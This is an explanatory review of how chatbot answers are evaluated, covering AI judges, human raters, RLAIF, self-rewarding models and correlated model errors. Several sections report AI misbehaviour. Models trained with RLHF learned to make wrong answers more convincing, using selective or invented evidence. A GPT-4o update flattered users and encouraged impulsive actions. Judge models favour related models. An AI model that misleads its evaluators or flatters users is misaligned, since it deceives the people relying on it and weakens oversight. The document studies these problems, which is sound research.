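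| Nurses' 200 labels alone | 65% | ±6.6 |
| Subtract the judge's excess | 68% | ±6.1 |
| Best weight for the judge | 67% | ±5.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 71% | about ±10 |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the nurses' labels alone because the method divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates, which magnifies any error in them. The method also doesn't use the nurses' 65% directly. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the acceptance rate and error rates that make the full set of labels most probable. It gives about 67% here, as does the best-weighted estimate.

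Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits to the maximum likelihood method. They use the human-labelled sample to calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, and rule out values outside it. In the hospital's case, the share of bad replies that the judge accepts would have to lie between roughly 36% and 50%. The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true rate lies outside them. In tests on artificial and real data, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that estimated the error rates separately for high- and low-confidence verdicts had an error up to about 30% below that of the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

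All these corrections depend on drawing the sample from the same replies that the judge will label. If the nurses had labelled only replies to questions about parking and visiting hours, the judge's ten-point excess would be weak evidence of its errors on replies about prognosis.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Labelling more replies by machine would hardly help the hospital. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, *n* human labels are worth at most

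*n* / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the nurses'. In this sample ρ is about 0.54, so 200 labels could be worth at most 284. The 10,000 verdicts already bring them to 282, and a million more would add only two. For the judge to double the value of the labels, the correlation would have to exceed 0.71.

In 2024 Florian Dorner and colleagues proved a more general limit. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This condition can easily hold when a developer uses an older judge to test a new model.

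An example shows why the condition matters. Experts mark 90% of a new model's answers as correct, and the judge agrees with the experts 88% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejecting right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject 100 wrong ones and 120 right ones, and the developer could not tell them apart from the verdict alone. The developer would still need about 61% as many human labels as without the judge.

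The hospital's judge does not meet Dorner's condition, since it agrees with the nurses on 80% of replies and the nurses accept only 65%. It could in principle save more than half of the labels, but it makes too many mistakes and saves about 29%. Human labels would remain the main source of precision, and the judge would be most useful for sorting or searching replies that nobody has time to read.

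### When more than one label is reasonable

The correction treats each nurse's label as the right answer, but earlier research on annotation found that people can disagree for good reasons. When they do, the way a developer asks for labels can determine which automated judge looks best.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares asking people to pick one label (a forced choice) with asking them to pick every label that seems reasonable (a response set).

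Suppose ten people read a sarcastic comment, and all of them think it could reasonably count as either toxic or harmless. When forced to choose, eight say "harmless", so that becomes the gold label. An automated judge that also rates both readings as reasonable but outputs "toxic" is marked wrong. Now suppose a website's policy is to hide any comment that at least half of people think could reasonably count as toxic. All ten think so here, so the website should hide the comment, and the judge's "toxic" label leads to the right decision even though it doesn't match the gold label.

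Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of text from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The judge they chose using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing an item to have several reasonable labels. This result covers one property and one dataset, and the loss could be smaller where most items have a clear answer.

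Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking for response sets, or adding a "maybe" option for people who find both labels reasonable. They also distinguish between the tasks a judge will perform. Estimating how common toxic comments are requires an accurate overall rate, while deciding which comments to hide requires the judge to match people's decisions on individual comments.

The same problem affects prediction-powered inference, because it usually treats a single human rating per item as the truth. The hospital's interval of about six points accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for how the nurses' ratings might have differed if they were asked another way.

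### Giving the judge a reference answer

People can also help a judge by writing a good reference answer for it to compare against. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues tested judges with and without reference answers. They found that judges without a correct reference agreed well with experts mainly on questions they could answer correctly themselves. References written by experts largely removed this weakness. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that reference answers supplied much of the expert judgement in their rubrics.

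A judge might score high on average agreement with experts by matching them on nearly every easy question, yet fail on the hard ones, where the hospital most needs a second opinion. Measuring agreement separately for easy and hard questions would reveal this.

A reference answer does not always make an automated judge reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The exam includes 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment on a case. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The judge model's assessments of the written work often differed from the official examining committee's, even though the method assumes that a judge can work from a reference answer. A legal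 judgment can reach the right result through a bad argument or cite the wrong provision, so a single reference answer gives the judge only part of what an examiner knows. One exam is too little to show how often automated judges fail on legal work.

### Can developers do without human labels?

Since human labels are expensive and inconsistent, some researchers would rather assess judges without them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose two tests of whether a judge's verdicts fit together:

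- If the judge prefers Answer A to Answer B, it should still do so when the answers appear in the opposite order.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C.

In one study, 13 models judged six answers to each of 650 questions, comparing every pair in both orders. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep their preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which all six answers came from the same model. Having judges write their own rubric before comparing answers reduced reversals by 16%.

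Feng and colleagues argue that people are not a gold standard either. In their test, human judgements of difficult pairs were inconsistent about a third of the time, and each comparison took more than ten minutes on average.

Simple consistency tests can expose a bad judge. If a judge reverses its preference when the two answers swap places, at least one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that does this on 25% of pairs can therefore be right in at most 87.5% of its verdicts. But passing the tests doesn't show that a judge is right, because a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also pass.

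*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge model can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. Nine people and two small judge models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet the correlation between their scores and the people's average was only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen. LLaMA's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The two models' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the people's, so using one model to check the other would have given false reassurance.

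Tiwari's result does not directly test Feng and colleagues' method, because repeating the same prompt is easier than keeping a preference when the order changes. The judges were also small, and an old, weak model wrote all the answers. The human raters agreed with each other unusually closely, at an average correlation of 0.97, so their disagreement can't explain the judges' poor results.

Feng and colleagues have evidence that consistency goes along with accuracy. Across the 13 models, their consistency measures correlated at about 0.8 with results on LLMBar, a test with human labels, and at almost 0.9 with results on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. Developers could reasonably use consistency to drop weak candidate judges before paying for labels. But Feng and colleagues needed human-labelled data to establish this correlation, which might not hold for a new task or for judges that share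 a bias. The hospital would still need its nurses to find out that the judge accepts ten points too many.

### When to label again

How well a judge agrees with people depends on the model, its instructions and the task. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) write that this agreement can shift when users' expectations change, annotators receive new guidelines, the chatbot behaves differently, or the developer replaces the judge with a newer model.

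Their experiments tested judges on online shopping conversations that three people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can take account of how far apart two ratings are. With a short rubric for toxicity, Qwen 3.5 9B had an alpha of −0.40, worse than chance. With the longer guidelines that the human annotators had used, it reached 0.76. Llama 3.1 8B rose from −0.54 to 0.64. One reason for its low score with the short rubric was that it had partly reversed the scale.

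A larger judge was not always better. On personalisation with the short rubric, the smallest Qwen model had an alpha of 0.22, while the version with about ten times as many parameters had −0.13. With the longer guidelines, the larger model had the higher alpha. A developer who switched to the larger model but kept the short rubric could have made the scores worse without noticing.

Janusko and colleagues then used the human ratings to adapt the judges. They left each model unchanged but trained 32 extra vectors, which act like additional words at the start of the prompt. All four models then agreed with people more closely on all three qualities than they had with the short rubric. The adapted Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with people more closely than two newer commercial judges that used the short rubric. These results somewhat favor the adapted judges, because each comes from the better of two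 training runs, as measured on the test data.

A judge trained on human labels still needs to be checked against new ones, because it may have learned habits of those annotators or features of those conversations. If the hospital adapted its judge to the 200 labelled replies, it would need a new random sample to measure the remaining errors. The size of that sample limits how small a change the hospital can detect. With another 200 labels, it would have a fair chance of detecting a rise in the judge's excess from 10 points to 20, but could easily miss a rise to 13.

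## How far can human judgement be trusted as a reference point?

Human judgement is a good reference point when raters can check an answer themselves and do so. It is less reliable when they lack the time or knowledge to find errors, or when a confident or flattering tone affects their ratings.

In all its corrections, the hospital treated the nurses' labels as right. Suppose the chatbot recommends a wrong dose of a painkiller and a nurse marks the reply acceptable. She may not know the right dose, or the reply's confident tone may have settled her doubts. Or she may have pasted the reply into another chatbot and copied its rating. The label would be the same in each case, so the hospital couldn't tell from it whether she needed a reference book, a warning about tone or a rule against using chatbots.

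### Wrong answers that convince people

RLHF makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly, so it could make errors harder to spot instead of rarer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Other people had already established the correct answers without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of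 34.

Wen and colleagues trained the models with automatic stand-ins for human raters. For reading, they tried one reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, and another based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model had produced each answer before or after training.

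| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

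The models' answers were barely more correct after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, so the rise reflects wrong answers becoming more convincing. Evaluators reported that the reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

More raters would not necessarily help. With the reward based on similar arguments, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before training and 41.5% after it, which is worse than tossing a coin. If five people voted on each answer, each with the same independent chance of being right, the majority would be right about 63% of the time before training and about 34% after it. The vote after training would therefore be less accurate than a single evaluator.

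### Did ordinary training cause this?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, which removed the information needed to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues ran this training themselves, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

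They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, giving both models the whole passage and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the original training.

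*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who have no time to check long articles. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned this choice.

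The critique by Chandna and colleagues also has gaps. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people. They found that the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

The human results are therefore still evidence that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after RLHF, but only weak evidence that ordinary training usually has this effect. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy when the model and its reward both have access to the evidence. If the reward depends only on how an argument sounds, a model can raise its score by becoming more persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products that learn from users' feedback.

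### Confident answers look more accurate

Raters also respond to style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers and another rate the answers' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who collects only an overall rating learns little about accuracy.

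Asking about accuracy separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different request. Being irrelevant didn't make these answers less accurate, but the crowdworkers still marked them as less factual, apparently because a poor overall impression influenced their other judgements.

Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their results with crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than answers in the model's usual style, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

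Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68 across all the answers. This could be partly because better answers sound more assertive, but the experiment with hidden instructions shows that tone also affects judgements of fact. Llama 2, the one model in the comparison known to have had extensive RLHF, was more assertive than others at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models are now old.

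Raters are also biased by whether an answer agrees with them. **Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people sometimes approve flawed answers of this kind, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. They add that in the study's human experiments, Sharma's team had told the model to deceive people. Those experiments show that a model can mislead raters with flattery, but not how often it does so without being told to.

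### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

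An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 0.6 points ahead. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering reply wins when

0.6*w* > 0.4(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 40%. Two changes that each shift 25% of the weight to users' ratings would be harmless separately, but together they would make flattery the better strategy.

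OpenAI's checks before release missed the fault for different reasons. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

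The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both depended on users' immediate approval. If people like flattery, it will score well in both training and the test. The expert testers offered a more independent judgement, but OpenAI gave it too little weight. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

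### Who produced the rating?

A crowdworker who earns a fixed fee per task can save effort by giving the task to a chatbot. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study, and applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It flagged 15 of them (33%) as ChatGPT's with a strict threshold and 21 (46%) with a looser one. With so few summaries, the true share written by ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The task was also easy to give to a chatbot, since a worker could paste in the instructions and the abstract.

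Later estimates differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk for repeatedly pasting in answers, copying survey text and pasting other text back, or admitting to using a language model. They couldn't confirm any individual case, and someone who wrote answers in another program could have been flagged too.

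The flagged answers would have given a misleading picture of public opinion. They typically covered four themes, while other people's answers covered one, but they were more like one another. Only 11% included a request for the drone operator to delete personal data, compared with 30% of the other answers.

Preventing participants from using AI is harder than noticing that they have. When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use it, they flagged nobody, but they had flagged only four people before, so the drop could be chance. On MTurk they blocked copying and pasting, yet still estimated that at least 27.5% of participants might have used a language model. In addition, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

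Programs can also answer surveys with no person involved. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes the political scientist's research showing that AI can rig online polls, though this doesn't establish how common such rigging is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human. On MTurk it flagged about 16% of 400 responses, and these were so poor that they probably came from simple scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them test its detector.

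The two figures for MTurk, 84% and 16%, don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Xu and Malkin looked mainly for people getting help from a language model, while the Prolific study looked for programs completing surveys. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who use a language model for help, programs that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and programs that maintain their own accounts on a survey platform, which are much harder to run. Two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal they submitted it to rejected it, but the distinction is still useful.

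Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed answers that seemed to be written by a language model. Of those 44, 57% had excluded such answers and 14% had kept some without special treatment. Nearly two-thirds had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were no faster than the rest, so checking speed alone could miss many of them.

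Most of this evidence concerns written answers, but the comparisons used in RLHF leave no text to inspect. Xu and Malkin couldn't tell whether the participants they flagged had also used a model for the multiple-choice questions.

Copied labels can also inflate an automated judge's measured agreement with people, as can showing nurses the judge's verdicts. If 30% of the hospital's labels came from a chatbot that always agreed with the judge, true agreement of 80% would be measured as 86%.

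### Does help from a model improve people's verdicts?

Expert raters can reduce mistakes, but they need enough time as well as knowledge. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators knew Python and could run the code, yet they misjudged 46% of the programs the model wrote after training. There are also too few experts to check everything, so developers may want a model to help people judge.

The simplest kind of help is a suggested verdict. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 annotators, who labelled quotes from community conversations by theme. In the main experiment, the quotes came from discussions about health and COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels GPT-4 suggested. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

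Without suggestions, about 40% of the crowd's labels overlapped with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not annotators knew that the suggestions came from AI. The annotators felt more confident but worked no faster.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without them, the crowd found 4 quotes in which people said they had based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when it had them. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones, its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases.

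Many of the quotes had no single correct label, so the study doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, cites research on tasks with correct answers, in which suggested labels made people less accurate when the model was wrong. This is another reason for people to choose their labels before they see a model's.

A critique is a more promising kind of help because it can point to something the rater can check. If the nurse sees only a model's verdict that a reply is acceptable, she has to trust it or judge the reply from scratch. A critique noting that the dose differs from the one on page 3 of the guidelines lets her check that page. She may still miss errors that the critique doesn't mention, so the hospital should compare verdicts made with and without critiques on replies with known faults.

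In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's false claims, even those the judge couldn't have found alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 and gave their main result in the paper's title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges couldn't read the whole story under discussion, but they had several other sources of information, as Chandna and colleagues point out. A judge with a single argument and nothing to check it against would be in much the same position as Wen and colleagues' reward model.

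### Work that few people can check

Only a few experts can judge very specialised work, such as the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. A crowdworker choosing between two advanced proofs could do little more than compare how clear and confident the writing seemed. Even a mathematician from another field might need weeks to find a single false step that invalidates a proof.

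A formal proof avoids most of this difficulty. Its author writes every step in a computer-readable language, such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. An elegant style has no effect on the result. The check also covers every case the theorem applies to, whereas code can pass two easy tests and still fail the other 32.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims. If a definition leaves out an important case, the program may correctly verify a different theorem from the one announced. Checking a few definitions is usually much easier than checking a long proof, but it takes someone who knows the field. People also have to judge whether the theorem is interesting. Formal proof can't help in the case of the frightened daughter, because no set of axioms settles whether Answer B is kinder than Answer A.

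### Is the problem the judgement or the way of collecting it?

Defenders of human judgement can reply that these faults lie in how developers collect judgements, and that the remedy is better collection. This reply is convincing when the same raters would change their verdicts under better conditions. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people without a time limit had established the right answers, so many of the hurried evaluators would probably have corrected themselves with more time. Copied answers are also a fault of collection, since the worker may well have an opinion that nobody recorded.

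Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies to reduce careless mistakes. These methods can't remove disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs, for instance about whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll also warn that very rigid rules can distort the understanding that researchers want to capture. If two sets of instructions produce different answers, researchers may be unable to show that one set is better until they decide what the answers are for.

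The reply is weakest for flattery. The people who tried the GPT-4o update gave their own opinions, and many may have sincerely liked it. Collecting those opinions more carefully could have confirmed this without making the update good. If OpenAI had instead asked them a week later whether the model's advice had helped, they might have been more critical. But to prefer that question to "Did you like this answer?", OpenAI would need a view about what ChatGPT should do for people, which users' ratings of single answers can't provide. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all, so even with a better question, the company would still have had to decide whose answers to follow.

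## What happens when models supply the judgements?

Models can replace people in choosing between answers for some kinds of training, and people like the results about as much as when people do the choosing. In the experiments so far, though, people still supplied other things, such as example answers, correct solutions or the final evaluation. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more model judges helps less than adding judges whose mistakes are independent.

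### AI feedback compared with human feedback

In an early study, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared training on human judgements with training on a model's judgements. They trained copies of a small language model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, on judgements about pairs of answers. People made the judgements for one set of copies, and a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, made them for the other. Researchers call training on a model's judgements reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

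Lee and colleagues gave the larger model two answers and asked which was better. They recorded the probability it assigned to each choice, so a verdict could be 60% in favour of one answer. They asked twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results. Human raters then judged what the trained models wrote.

| Human raters' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
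|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply harmless | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The result for harmlessness is harder to interpret because raters judged only whether each reply was harmless, so a useless reply could pass. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

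People still did much of the work. They wrote the Reddit posts to be summarised and the reference summaries used to train the starting model. Lee and colleagues also used 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons to choose the wording of the labelling prompt for each task, picking the version whose labels agreed best with them.

With the best prompt wording, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people. The comparison favours the model because its figure comes only from pairs on which the human annotators had been confident. A much smaller labelling model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the pairs, but after another model was trained on its labels, raters preferred that model's summaries to those it wrote before the training 68% of the time. Training can apparently improve a model even when many of the labels are wrong,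 at least on this task.

Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction may do more damage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer an answer with the probability that a model does. Suppose 70% of relatives prefer Answer B, in which the chatbot asks before giving a prognosis, but the labelling model chooses B 90% of the time. A test against the majority's choice would find no error. But in the earlier example with *β* = 1, a chatbot trained on the model's labels would give Answer B 69% of the time, compared with 37% if it were trained on the relatives' preferences.

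### Models that reward themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, went further and had a model judge its own answers. They started with Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 requests and answers that people had written. They also gave it 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written these examples, but the researchers kept only those whose scores agreed with human rankings. Each round of training then worked as follows:

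1. A separate, unchanging model writes new requests that resemble the human-written ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. It scores each answer out of five, three times over, and averages the scores.
4. Its best and worst answers form a pair, and direct preference optimisation makes the better one more likely.

The model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo 9.94% of the time before the first round and 20.44% after two rounds. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so the results mostly show that one model's preferences had moved closer to another's. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually.

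Later methods are designed to make the model a better judge. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method in which the model also judges its own judgements, because a judge that stops improving makes reward hacking more likely. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

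In the simpler version of self-reward that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns to it. Suppose a chatbot gives Answer A, which opens with the survival figure, 80% of the time and Answer B 20%. With *β* = 1, one round of ideal training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The chatbot then gives Answer A 94% of the time, and 99.6% of the time after a second round. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually its best, as it may be in arithmetic. But the training adds no information about what relatives want, so if they prefer Answer B, it makes the chatbot worse. Similarly, the small model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* that learned moral argument from its own rewards came no closer to people's ratings.

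The strongest recent results come from tasks where a program can check the answer. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model set itself coding problems and checked its solutions with a program that runs Python code. The model trained on no human-written problems, yet it did better overall at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them. People had still written the text it first learned language from and the tests used to measure its progress.

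No such program exists for most medical advice, where Gunjal and colleagues' model needed reference answers to write rubrics as good as physicians'.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using a different model as the judge can catch a model's errors only if the two make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second collection of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

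Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from models of a given accuracy.

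Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are designed to tempt people too. Neither study shows that models share more errors with each other than people do. But the reason the errors match matters little to a developer who needs a judge to catch them.

Shared errors can distort a judge model's scores. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 70 right, including 65 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on nine of them (60%), which the judge marks as correct. The weaker model therefore scores 74 instead of 70. A better model gets 90 right, including 77 that the judge also gets right. The judge marks the other 13 as wrong and marks about four shared wrong answers as correct, so the better model scores 81 instead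 of 90. This kind of judge misses most of the ways in which another model is better than it. Kim and colleagues found both distortions in their data, with weaker models scoring too high and better models too low.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weak models may also have lowered the majority's score.

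Judge models that mark free-text answers also give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The more similar models may have been better models, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had beaten the smaller Qwen model by 51% to 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The study can't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, because no one knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

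The same study has encouraging evidence for AI supervision. Goel and colleagues took small models that had learned a task from correct labels and used them to label training data for larger models. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small models scored only 79.2%. Correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%. The gains were largest where the two models had initially made different mistakes, but the trend towards shared errors would make such pairs harder to find.

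### Judges that favour their own students

Developers often use one model to write training data for another. If a related model then judges the trained model, it may reward its own style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. All three larger models then judged the copies against each other.

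For each pair of judges, Li and colleagues calculated the percentage by which each student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under both judges, then averaged the two students' percentages. Suppose GPT-4o picks each student half the time, while Gemini picks its own student 70% of the time. GPT-4o's student wins 50% under its teacher and 30% under Gemini, an average of 40%, so its excess is 10/40, or 25%. For Gemini's student, the excess is 10/60, or about 17%. The pair's score is the average of the two, about 21%.

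| Judges | Mistral-7B as the student | Qwen-2.5-14B as the student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. As the invented example shows, one biased judge is enough to produce a high score, so these results don't establish that all three models favour their students. Li and colleagues also tested judges that were related but not identical to the teachers. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with more distantly related models.

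The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer would not reveal the bias. Style seems to be part of the cause. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with one right answer, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones, so it is likely to matter most for questions like the daughter's, which have no answer key that could be used to detect it.

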